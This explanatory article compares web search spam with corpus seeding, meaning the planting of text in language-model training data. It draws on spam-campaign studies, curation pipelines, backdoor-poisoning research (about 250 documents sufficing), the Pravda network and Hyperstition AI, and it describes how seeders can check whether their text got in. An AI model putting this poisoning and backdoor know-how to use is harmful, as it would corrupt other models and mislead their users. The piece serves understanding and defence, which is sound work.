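# Search spam needs a top ranking, corpus seeding needs inclusion: how the two goals differ and which defenses carry over

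## How a web page reaches search results and training corpora

Search engines and large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) both depend on crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page on the public web and save what they find. A search engine keeps the saved pages and chooses among them each time somebody types a query. The developer of a language model cleans the pages, discards most of them and trains the model on the rest.

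Web spam consists of pages or links made to gain a higher search ranking than the content deserves. Corpus seeding means publishing text so that it enters the training data of future language models and changes what they say or do. Search companies have fought web spam for more than two decades. Whether their defenses would also stop corpus seeding depends on what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it.

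In an invented example, the maker of a slug bait called Fernway puts up a small website with an article falsely claiming that the bait does dogs no harm. The maker may want the article to appear at the top of the results when dog owners search for slug bait, or may want next year's chatbots to recommend Fernway. The article could be identical in both cases.

### The route to a results page

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving, and warns site owners in its guide that it guarantees none of the three.

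No central register of web pages exists, so Google has to discover the Fernway article through a link from a page it already knows or through a sitemap, a list of addresses that a site's owner submits. Without either, Google won't find the article. Even after finding it, Google won't retrieve it if it sits behind a login, if the server keeps failing, or if the site's robots.txt file, a text file listing what crawlers should leave alone, blocks it. These requirements should pose little difficulty for the maker of Fernway, who runs the site and wants visitors.

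Indexing is more selective. Google works out what the article is about and groups it with pages that have similar content. It then picks one page from each group, the canonical page, which search results normally show. If the article repeats text that already appears on twenty other sites, Google may choose one of those pages instead. It may also leave the article out of the index because its quality is low. Google says the index contains hundreds of billions of web pages.

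Serving happens anew for every query. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005), a paper whose vocabulary is still standard, explains that a search engine usually combines two scores. Relevance measures how well a page's text matches the query. Importance measures how popular the page is regardless of the query, and search engines often infer it from links. Under PageRank, a well-known measure of importance, a page scores high when other high-scoring pages link to it.

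TF-IDF, the classic measure of relevance, takes each word that appears in both the query and the page, multiplies the word's share of the page's text by its rarity in the whole collection, and adds up the results. If a word makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, and 4 of the 40 documents in the collection contain it, it adds (6/30) × (40/4) = 2 to the page's score. Modern ranking is far more complex. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops returns different pages in Paris and Hong Kong.

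The Fernway article can fail at this last stage even if nobody deletes it. Google tells site owners that an indexed page may still not appear in results, for instance because it has little to do with what people search for. Google may also deliberately rank a site lower or remove it from results if the site breaks its spam policies.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as deliberate action meant to win a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", given the page's true value. Their example is a search for "Kaiser pharmacy" on a major search engine of the time. The second result came from a site with thousands of pages that repeated the same few definitions and linked to one another. The page was a problem because it ranked so high despite being of no evident use to anyone looking for a pharmacy.

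The definition does not depend on whether a page is true. An accurate page that owes its rank to purchased links is spam, while the Fernway article is false but not spam if its maker does nothing to raise its ranking. Google's current policies keep the core of this definition, describing spam as attempts to deceive users or to get content featured prominently. In May 2026 the company added attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its own search results, as the trade site Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026). The addition concerns what Google Search displays, so it does not cover planting text for another company's next model.

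### The route into a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, often a word or a piece of one. In training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, and after each batch a procedure slightly adjusts the parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine the model's predictions. The model stores whatever it retains of the Fernway article as small changes to those numbers and keeps no index of pages.

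Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that gives away a new crawl of the web about once a month. Its archive now runs to more than 10 petabytes and, by Common Crawl's own count, over 300 billion pages. The crawl of August 2026 contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, as Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were ones that no earlier crawl had visited. (The organization's home page advertises three to five billion new pages a month, which is well above what that crawl delivered.)

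So a single crawl is tiny next to Google's index and can easily leave out the Fernway article. The crawler obeys robots.txt and prioritizes sites near the well-linked core of the web. Marketers kept asking Stephen Burns, who works for Common Crawl, why a page that ranks well on Google would be invisible to chatbots. Part of his answer in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) is that common security and content-delivery services now block AI crawlers by default, without the site's owner noticing. He writes, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." That is slightly overstated, because developers also gather text in other ways. Nor does being in the crawl guarantee being in a model, since most of what Common Crawl collects never reaches one.

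A curation pipeline is the series of steps that turns crawled pages into a training corpus. The largest AI companies reveal little about their pipelines, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process behind its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step.

One team began with 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from the end of 2024, which together held 252.6 billion documents. Software first stripped each page down to its main text. Simple rules then removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, along with pages that were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. The team then removed exact copies, near-copies and long passages that recurred across the corpus, leaving 9.7 billion. Two small classifiers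 sorted these by topic and quality, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents.

Dividing the last figure by the first would misrepresent the Fernway article's chances, because the 252.6 billion include a page once for each time a crawl captured it, and removing duplicates normally keeps one copy. Removing exact copies alone eliminated two thirds of what had passed the rules.

Whether the article enters a corpus also depends on which company's pipeline processes it. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan built an English corpus from twelve years of Common Crawl. They concluded that the usual rules discard too much good technical writing, so they dropped or loosened several. Their version kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, where the conventional rules would have kept 12.7 billion. They then used a model to score the remaining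 documents for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed any that fell short on one or more of these. This left 23.2 billion before further removal of duplicates. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) documents another company's pipeline, which includes a separate classifier for content that the company's policies prohibit. A false but well-written article about slug bait might pass all of these steps or fail any of them. None of the steps, as the developers describe them, checks whether slug bait is safe for dogs.

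Documents that pass the filters do not all count equally in training. The Olmo 3 team divided its web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then decided how much of each of the 480 groups to use. In one example, they drop the bottom 40 percent of a topic and include the top 5 percent seven times. Showing the model some documents more often than others is called upsampling. It resembles a ranking, except that the developer does it before training and without a query.

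A developer then trains each model once, rather than every time a user asks a question, but that training may include the same document more than once. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of the earlier OLMo 2 was trained on its main corpus once, and the 32-billion-parameter version one and a half times. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in a first stage and then on another 100 billion tokens of selected material. More than a fifth of that material was high-quality web pages from Common Crawl, so a good page can appear in both stages.

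All this produces a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. It continues texts and has little training in answering questions politely or refusing harmful requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, this meant imitating sample answers, then learning from pairs of better and worse answers, then earning rewards for answers that a program could check. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the earlier phases took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

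If the Fernway article has come this far, it is what research papers call a poisoned document, one planted in the training data. Its maker hopes to change a model's recommendation, but other seeders may have different aims. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who want a model to repeat certain claims and attackers who want to damage the model itself, for instance by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense. Such damage can take the form of a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Graf and colleagues also point out that a seeder need not own a website, since many sites publish comments from strangers.

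### Storing a page and learning from it

The two routes start alike and differ most at the end. A bad page in a search engine's index does no harm as long as nobody sees it in the results, but a language model learns from every document it trains on. A spammer therefore needs a high ranking, while a seeder may need only inclusion in the corpus. Both claims are first approximations, and the evidence qualifies them.

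Spam pages burden a search engine even when they rank too low for users to see. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that useless pages enlarge the index and make every query more expensive to process. The search company bears that expense, which doesn't harm the people searching.

Every document in the training mix changes a model's parameters slightly, but not necessarily enough to change its answers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents reliably created a backdoor in models of various sizes, while 100 failed to. Upsampling makes some documents count several times. Post-training can also weaken the effect of planted documents. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, larger models lost more of it in post-training than smaller ones did. Many chatbots now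 look up web pages while they answer, so search ranking matters for them too.

Control over the page is also split among more parties on the training side. Google runs its own crawler, index and ranking, and can stop the Fernway article at any of them. For training data, as Graf and colleagues observe, the owner of a website decides whether strangers can post there, either the developer or an organization such as Common Crawl decides what to fetch, and the developer decides what to keep. The seeder has little or no direct say in these decisions, but no single defender controls them all either, unless the developer does its own crawling.

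Mistakes are also harder to undo in a trained model than in search results. If Google learns in March that Fernway harms dogs, it can push the article down so that later searches no longer turn it up. A model that has already trained on the article can't be corrected this way, and Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may mean training it again from scratch. Taking the article offline doesn't help much, because Common Crawl's raw files are immutable once written and developers go on using old ones. The Meituan corpus, which appeared in July 2026, includes crawls dating back to 2013.

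## What a search spammer needs: a place on the first page

A spam page in Google's index earns nothing until a searcher clicks on it, and most people click near the top of the results. *Fashion Crimes* (Moore, Leontiadis and Christin, 2011), a study of spam around trending news topics, uses click rates measured earlier by Joachims and coworkers. In those measurements, 43 percent of users clicked on the first result, 17 percent clicked on the second, and 98.9 percent clicked on nothing beyond the first page of ten results.

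Those measurements are more than fifteen years old and predate the AI-written answers that Google now shows in its results. A searcher satisfied with such an answer has less reason to click on anything, so today's shares may be lower at every position. For a spammer, the steep drop matters more than the exact percentages.

### What a position is worth

A page can appear in the results for many queries, so its income is a sum over all of them:

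income per month = sum over queries of (searches per month × click share at the page's position × income per visit)

Moore and colleagues used the first two terms to estimate traffic. From July 2010 to April 2011, they ran trending searches on Google and Yahoo every four hours and noted where each suspect site ranked. They credited the site with four hours' worth of the query's monthly searches, multiplied by the click share for its position. They counted anything below position 10 as zero. By this estimate, sites with little on them except advertisements drew 39 million visits in nine months.

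The third term depends on what the spammer sells. In *Search + Seizure*, a study of counterfeit luxury goods sellers, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) report that a fake handbag selling for $250 may cost as little as $20 to make, and that one counterfeit Chanel store made roughly one sale for every 151 visits. Combining these figures gives $230 / 151, or about $1.52 per visit. This overstates the seller's profit because it leaves out shipping, payment processing and the cost of the spam itself.

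One sale in 151 visits is about 0.7 percent, which falls between two estimates for a different trade, illicit online pharmacies. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, found 21 websites that handled payments for these pharmacies and received about 855,000 visits a month. They attributed three quarters of those visits to drug buyers and divided the result by the 20 million visits they estimated came from spam results. This gives a sales rate of 3.2 percent, or about 0.3 percent if only one in ten visitors to a payment page paid.

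Suppose that people type a handbag query 10,000 times a month and click once each time. The click rates that Moore and colleagues quote don't include positions 10 and 30, but we can set limits by assuming that the share of clicks never rises further down the list. The top two results get 60 percent of clicks, so position 1 gets at least half of that, or 3,000 clicks a month. Positions 3 to 10 share 38.9 percent, so position 10 gets at most an eighth of that, or about 486 clicks. All later pages share 1.1 percent, so position 30, the twentieth place after the first page, gets at most a twentieth of that, or between 5 and 6 clicks.

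| Position | Click share | Visits per month | Sales per month | Income per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 4,300 | 28 | $6,550 |
| 10 | at most 4.9% | 486 | 3.2 | $740 |
| 30 | at most 0.055% | 5.5 | 0.04 | $8 |

At position 30 the seller would wait more than two years for a single sale. A search company therefore doesn't have to find and delete every spam page. Moving this page from first place to thirtieth removes more than 99.8 percent of its income, even though it stays in the index.

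Adding more pages for the same query has diminishing returns. First place gets 43 percent of the clicks and the entire first page gets 98.9 percent, so a spammer who already holds first place can only a little more than double their income by adding nine pages. Pages beyond those earn almost nothing. To grow further, the spammer has to rank for more queries, and a hundred obscure queries with 100 searches each are worth as much as one query with 10,000.

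### Ten places and many claimants

The Fernway article can enter the first page for "slug bait" only by displacing another page. How hard that is depends on which sites already hold the ten places. Long-established sites run by garden retailers and veterinary clinics would be difficult to displace, but reaching the first page may take almost no effort for a query that nobody has written a good page for.

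Moore and colleagues found this pattern in trending searches. Sites carrying malicious software appeared in the results for 38 percent of terms that peaked at fewer than 1,000 searches a day, but only 6.2 percent of terms that peaked above 100,000. The share of terms with ad-filled sites in their results fell from 60 percent to 17.4 percent. These sites also did worse on queries for which advertisers pay more per click, even though their owners should want those queries most. Legitimate sites may compete harder for these queries, or search companies may police them more carefully, but the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

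In searches for prescription drugs, by contrast, illicit pharmacies appeared more often for popular queries. Leontiadis and colleagues ran 218 drug queries on Google every day for about nine months in 2010 and 2011, collecting up to 64 results for each. The least popular queries returned an average of 24 addresses of illicit pharmacies and 13 of health-information sites, while the most popular returned 54 and 6. In the main six months of data, 2,129 illicit pharmacies appeared directly in the results, compared with nine legitimate ones.

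The drug sellers competed mainly with other spammers for the top place. Hacked sites that forward searchers to a pharmacy ranked first about a third of the time, spam posted on blogs and forums 30 percent of the time, illicit pharmacies under their own names 22 percent, and health-information sites 5 percent.

The counterfeit trade was just as crowded. Wang and colleagues identified 52 separate campaigns, of which at least 14 targeted Louis Vuitton buyers and at least 17 targeted Uggs buyers. On December 1, 2013, 34.6 percent of the results they collected for Beats By Dre headphones were spam. A campaign they labeled NEWSORG supplied more than half of this spam, and another called KEY supplied about a sixth. Three smaller campaigns supplied about half of the rest, and the researchers could not tie the remainder to any campaign. NEWSORG's peak, measured across all its brands, ended on December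 17. From the start of 2014, a campaign called MOONKIS was filling results for the same headphones.

Demoting a spammer may not help the searcher, which complicates the defender's job. When a search company demotes one seller of fake headphones, the next page in line moves up, and it may belong to another such seller. The first spammer still loses the income.

### Campaigns that researchers measured

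In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) studied a single search spam operation, a network of hacked websites that they called GR. The software on each site showed Google's crawler a page about whatever was in the news, with links to other sites in the network. People who clicked on that page in Google's results landed on a scam, often for fake antivirus software. Site owners who visited their own sites directly saw nothing unusual.

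The researchers asked roughly 40 owners of hacked sites for a copy of the software before one supplied it. They used it to track the network from October 2011 to June 2012. The network was small, averaging 695 active sites and never exceeding 939, while networks that send spam email have tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. To see how well the network had worked earlier, the researchers matched its sites against a separate collection of Google results for trending searches, gathered every four hours from April 2011.

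For ten days that April, the network supplied 58 percent of the search results in the collection that showed different content to crawlers and users. On its peak day, it supplied 3,041 of 4,426 such results. Over six months, 3,822 of its hacked sites appeared in search results, and 2,128 of them forwarded visitors to scams, most for less than a week.

The operator used most of the network's sites to raise the rankings of a few others. In the first weeks of tracking, 12 sites received between 100 and 1,000 links a day from the rest of the network, 71 received between 10 and 100, and 532 received fewer than 10. Wang and colleagues explain this concentration by the fact that a few top positions bring more visitors than many low ones.

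Other data suggest that a count of spam pages is a poor measure of a campaign's reach. *deSEO*, by John, Yu and colleagues, describes an attack that affected more than 5,000 domains and drew more than 81,000 visits, or about 16 per domain. In the drug searches, Leontiadis and colleagues scored each hacked site by how often and how high it appeared, halving the weight for every ten places down the list. The top 1 percent of sites had 32 percent of the total score, and the top 10 percent had 81 percent. Clicks fall much faster with rank than that weighting does, so visits were probably even more concentrated.

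The counterfeit study is the best source on how a fall in rank affects sales. From November 2013 to July 2014, Wang and colleagues collected the top 100 Google results each day for 1,600 queries, covering sixteen brands or types of goods. They found 2.7 million spam results. These came from about 27,000 doorways, sites that appear in the results only to send visitors to a shop, and led to 7,484 shops.

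Getting into the top 100 was generally easier than getting into the top 10. For Uggs, spam peaked at 38 percent of the top 100 results and 18 percent of the top 10. For Beats By Dre, the peaks were 37 and 23 percent. KEY, with 1,980 doorways, held at most 172 of the 16,000 monitored top-ten places on any day.

The researchers estimated sales from the shops' order numbers, which ran in sequence. They started an order, noted its number, left without paying, and repeated this about a week later. The difference between the two numbers is the number of orders customers started in between. Some of those customers will also have left without paying, so the method overstates sales, but it shows whether business is rising or falling.

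KEY's presence in the results collapsed in mid-December 2013, and orders at its shops slowed soon afterward. The payoff formula predicts this, but the cause is uncertain. Google may have demoted the doorways, its warning that a site might be hacked may have deterred users, or the operator may have stopped working on the campaign. KEY's shops no longer processed orders when the researchers later tried to buy something, so the business may have been closing for some other reason and lost its rankings as a result.

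MOONKIS fits the formula less well. For most of March 2014 it had almost no results in the top 10 and hundreds in the rest of the top 100, yet orders at its shops stayed high and steady. Wang and colleagues infer that lower rankings have value too, and that a search company might have to push such pages out of the top 100.

That would be a serious exception if it held generally, but their data suggest that they may have missed some of the rankings. Visitor records from the counterfeit Chanel store showed 174 doorways sending it customers, and their daily searches had found only 83 of these. The store was getting much of its traffic through pages they never saw, presumably because people were typing queries outside their list. MOONKIS could likewise have ranked first for searches that nobody was monitoring. It also had only 95 doorways, against 926 for NEWSORG, and still did well in the headphone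 results, so the number of pages clearly didn't limit it.

GR's income, by contrast, stopped because the FBI moved against the fake antivirus trade in June 2011. Over the following months, many of the network's pages still appeared in Google's results, but hardly any forwarded visitors to a scam. This reduced the income per visit in the formula, so the remaining positions were worth little. The operator later tried pirated software, pay-per-click advertising and other schemes, but never at the earlier scale.

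None of these campaigns stayed at full strength for long. Wang and colleagues measured the shortest period that contained at least 60 percent of each campaign's spam results, and found that it averaged 51 days for the counterfeiters. Web spam as a whole lasted longer. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) continued the drug searches until September 2013. Hacked sites that forwarded visitors rose from around 30 percent of results in late 2010 to nearly 60 percent in late 2012, then declined. They were only slightly less common in the top 10. Over the whole period from November 2010, licensed pharmacies made up 0.2 percent of the results.

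### Rank, visits and sales as feedback

A spammer can learn a page's rank by typing in the query. All the researchers above did much the same without any help from Google, and some repeated it every four hours. If the maker of Fernway rewrites the title of the slug-bait article, they can see whether its rank has changed by running a few searches over the next few days.

A spammer can measure visits just as quickly. Ordinary web-server software records when each visitor arrived and often which page they came from. The operators of 647 counterfeit shops had left these statistics open to the public, so the researchers could read them. The Chanel store recorded 93,509 visits in July and August 2014. For 60 percent of these, the record included the referring page, so the operator could tell which doorways were bringing in visitors.

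Spammers make their money from sales, which come soon after the visits. At one sale per 151 visits, two months of traffic brought the Chanel store about 620 orders. If a doorway ranks well but brings thousands of visitors who don't buy, the spammer can see that and point it at a different shop. When a brand owner seized the address of one campaign's British Abercrombie shop, the campaign pointed its doorways at a replacement within 24 hours.

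New spam pages could rise in the rankings just as quickly. During GR's ten-day surge, Wang and colleagues reran queries that had just returned the network's first results. Within a day, its results for those queries had grown from 374 to 1,089. For the search "the ten commandments list", its results rose from one to 20 in 16 hours. Google took more than 48 hours to begin counteracting the spam, so the operator could learn what worked and profit from it in the meantime.

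Leontiadis and colleagues, writing about the drug trade, describe ranking as harder than this. They call it a slow process and say high-ranking websites are scarce. The two accounts can both be true if the competition differs. A topic that entered the news this morning has few established pages, while dozens of sellers have competed over the well-known drug names for years. In both trades, spammers also saved time by breaking into sites that already had a good reputation. University sites made up 6 percent of the hacked sites in the drug results but had 35 percent of the total score for frequency and position.

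Quick feedback makes trial and error practical. GR's operator released at least ten versions of the software between August 2010 and March 2012. Successive versions built pages differently and targeted different searches, moving from trending news to cheap software, then to software for Apple computers, and finally to Google's image search. The drug spammers recovered in a similar way after Google changed its ranking method in February 2011. The share of results that forwarded visitors to other sites fell by 2.3 percentage points after the change, but by June it was 15.5 points higher than in April.

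The feedback is noisy, however. A page can drop because Google has penalized it, because a rival has overtaken it or because Google has changed how it ranks all pages, and the spammer sees only the drop. Spammers also don't always act on what they could find out. GR's operator could have stopped sending links to hacked sites once their owners had cleaned them up, since those links no longer benefited the operator, but 506 of 508 such sites were still receiving links in late February 2012. Wang and colleagues take the network's stable membership as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it, and an operator under little pressure can tolerate that kind of waste.

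## What a corpus seeder needs, and how a seeder can tell whether it worked

A spammer whose page stays at position 30 has failed, whatever the page is about. Seeders have no single test like that, because how much of their text has to reach the corpus depends on what they want the model to do.

### What seeders want from a model

Planting a backdoor takes little text. Its trigger appears almost nowhere else on the web, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from other documents. This may be why Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, even for their largest model. But the backdoor does nothing until somebody gets the trigger into the model's input.

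A claim about an obscure subject has little competition. Hardly anyone but its maker writes about the product Fernway, for example. Suppose the maker gets 20 articles into a corpus that holds five others about Fernway, all of similar length. The maker then has a topic share of 80 percent. Topic share is the fraction of the corpus's text on one question that comes from the seeder.

Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) points out that propagandists can create one by inventing something to write about. Nobody else has a reason to write about an invented event until a fact-checker notices the story. For example, on February 3, 2026, twenty websites of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network carried a story about a phone call in which Ukraine's president supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the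 situation at the front was catastrophic. The posts cited an article by a Belgian entertainment radio station. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that had reported the call and concluded that it probably never took place (DFRLab, *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*, 2026).

Shifting a model's answer to a contested question, such as whether slug bait in general endangers dogs, is harder because vets, regulators and dog owners have written about it for decades. To supply a tenth of the text on a question, a seeder needs 10 pages if there are 90 others, but 10,000 if there are 90,000 others. A tenth may still be too little to change the answer.

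Some seeders want to change how a model behaves in general, or how it represents itself. Their text competes with everything else people have written about AI, from science fiction to news reports, and its effect also has to last through post-training.

Companies have a more modest goal, which is to get the model to recognize their names. In a post for Common Crawl, Stephen Burns (2026) describes search consultants who have begun to ask why chatbots recommend certain websites so often, and whether the training data explains it. This kind of seeding can be honest. If Fernway's maker only wants chatbots to recognize the name, a few accurate pages may be enough. Getting them to recommend Fernway over better-known baits means competing with everything written about those baits.

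### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of corpus seeding. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in *Portal Kombat* (2024). The agency found 193 sites in three groups. The oldest group, 147 sites created from 2013 onward, carried mostly harmless news about towns and regions in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 sites, created after the 2022 invasion, targeted Russian speakers in Ukraine. The last five, created in June 2023 with "pravda" in their names, targeted readers in Western countries.

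The sites only republished posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, using machine translation where necessary. Archived copies of two early sites show the logo of TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the network kept publishing.

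By November 2026, the dataset in CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) contained more than 15 million articles from 88 websites in 47 languages. The previous version had just over 7 million, but the increase could reflect wider collection as well as more publishing. In April, DFRLab had put the network at more than 150 websites and 80 languages. The figures may differ partly because researchers count sites differently, since many of the network's addresses redirect to the same one.

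The most quoted figure, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation from ten sites. It comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, picked ten of 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025. The average was 213.4 articles. Multiplied by 97, that gives about 20,700 articles every two days, or nearly 3.8 million a year. (The project's own total is lower because of a slip in the multiplication.)

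One site, in Serbian, supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The project thinks its figure is too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The estimate was soon reported as a count. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024.

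The sites would frustrate anyone who tried to read them. The American Sunlight Project found no search function, photos and videos that overlapped, and home pages that sometimes wouldn't scroll. VIGINUM noticed that the translation software had rendered the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

Few people tried to read them. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. If it was already publishing at the pace measured in January, it put out more than 50 articles for every visit. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer.

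The American Sunlight Project considers three explanations for all this and stresses that more than one may be true:

- **Reaching models.** The operators may want crawlers to collect the articles so that language models train on them. The project calls this LLM grooming.
- **Mass saturation.** They may be publishing so much that people come across it anyway and other websites cite it.
- **Repetition to persuade people.** People tend to believe a claim more after meeting it several times, an effect that psychologists call illusory truth. Seeing it in several apparently separate places may strengthen the effect.

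The poor design and tiny audience fit the idea that the network is aimed at models, but the project's other evidence is weaker. The project notes that the network started in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, but VIGINUM found the same template and automated copying on the sites from 2022, most of which predate ChatGPT. The project also counts search optimization as a sign that the operators were targeting machines, though people who want human readers optimize for search too. VIGINUM saw the French site at the top of Google for an obscure query about current events, and the five "pravda" sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. Posting the same article on dozens of sites also doesn't suit a training corpus especially well, since developers such as the Olmo 3 team remove copies.

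The Pravda network reaches people through other websites, as the saturation explanation predicts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 outside sites that had linked to Pravda articles within a year. It examined one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81 percent of those pages treated the Pravda article as credible. They included pages from The Atlantic and Politico. The operators may have planned this, or it may be a side effect of publishing so much.

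These investigations inferred the network's purpose from how its sites look and behave, because none had an internal document showing it. The American Sunlight Project worded its conclusion cautiously, with "may" and "appears". Two others were firmer, based on the same kind of outside evidence. NewsGuard, in Meduza's account, called influencing chatbots the main goal, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the network as "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain models.

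Better evidence of intent exists for a different Russian operation. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. The Ukrainian article *росія готує мережу фейкових Wikipedia* (2026) ("Russia is preparing a network of fake Wikipedias") says the documents describe a strategy of using fake websites and Wikipedia clones to influence search engines and chatbots' answers.

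### Hyperstition AI

A hyperstition is an idea that comes true because people spread it. Aaron Silverbook's project, Hyperstition AI, starts from the worry that stories about treacherous AI could come true this way, because a model that trains on enough of them might learn that AI systems are treacherous. On his funding page, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook openly proposed publishing stories with the opposite message for future models to train on.

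He guessed that training sets contain about a trillion words, that perhaps a billion of these are fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in about 70 percent of that fiction. That would leave 300 million words of fiction in which the AI behaves well. Generating a 100,000-word book with a language model costs a few dollars, so doubling that amount would take 3,000 books and about $7,000. ACX Grants, a program run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave him $5,000.

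The figures are rough, as he says. Olmo 3, for example, trained on several times as much text. His argument depends more on the ratio of kind to hostile AI than on the total, but he counts words on the internet, and a curation pipeline might keep a much smaller share of mass-produced novels than of older fiction.

Silverbook's first progress report announced 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell existing plots with a helpful AI companion added. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, travels with one. Readers of the blog had sent in about two hundred plot ideas, but most gave the models too little structure. Silverbook instead took about 2,000 plots from chatbot summaries of popular public-domain fiction and the other 3,000 from a collection of plot summaries.

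Silverbook released the novels as one compressed file on a site where researchers share datasets. A developer can choose to download that file, but a crawler that saves web pages won't get 5,000 readable novels from it. He wrote that people at AI labs were already experimenting with the novels. Neither of his progress reports gives a result from those experiments.

The test he does report used different stories. For *Special Persona Training*, his second progress report, the project generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, featuring an invented kind of benevolent being that always helps humanity. Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, trained a model on this sort of material, then told it in the instructions that precede each conversation that it was one of these beings. The aim was to avoid the influence of existing stories about AI rather than outnumber them.

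Silverbook calls the first results "mildly positive". Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories. He had not expected much to begin with, and he became more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI a character.

The experiment doesn't show that seeding works. Geodesic put the stories straight into the training data, so they never had to get past a crawler or a filter. It also wrote the model's instructions, which a seeder can't do for another company's chatbot. Its plan included a control model, but Silverbook has no control for the novels he released. If next year's chatbots are kinder, he won't be able to tell whether his novels contributed. His reports also don't establish that any company's training corpus contains them.

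### From the crawl to the chatbot

A planted document can pass some of the stages needed to change a chatbot's behavior and fail at a later one, so success has several measures. Outsiders can observe some of these much more easily than others.

| Measure of success | Who can observe it |
|---|---|
| Present in a public crawl | Anyone |
| Present in the final corpus | The developer, or anyone if the developer releases the corpus |
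| Learned by the base model | The developer, or anyone who can test the base model if the developer releases it |
| Visible in the deployed model | Anyone, but without knowing the cause |

A seeder can check a public crawl in minutes. Common Crawl runs an index server where anyone can choose a crawl, enter a website's address and see which of its pages the crawler captured. DFRLab searched the archive and found roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025. A captured page can still lack the text a seeder wanted included. DFRLab found no article text in several archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms. Public indexes also don't cover AI companies' own crawls.

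Developers usually keep the final corpus secret. When a developer releases it, as the Allen Institute for AI does, anyone can search it for a planted document. Some developers also say what they leave out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes a pipeline that excludes websites under EU sanctions and names the Pravda network among them. The network's operators can learn from the paper that they failed to get into at least one model's corpus, no matter how many of their pages are in Common Crawl.

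Outsiders can test what a base model has learned only if its developer releases it, and few large base models are public. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023, by typing in the opening of a known article and checking whether the model continued it word for word. The model produced an almost exact continuation of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT that repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

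The researchers then tested articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages, but the model reproduced none of the text they tried. The test can't show whether Meta filtered out the pages or the model trained on them without memorizing their wording. A model can pick up a claim without being able to recite the article it came from. The test is of little use so far for the Pravda network itself, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ends.

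Anyone can question a deployed chatbot, but it is hard to trace an answer to its cause. A false claim may come from a web page the chatbot has just looked up rather than from its training data. Answers to the same prompt can also vary. In April 2025, the academic study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put the same 13 prompts to several instances of four chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the same prompt differed on whether they supported the false claim in 17 percent of comparisons. A seeder who asks only once may therefore get the desired answer by chance.

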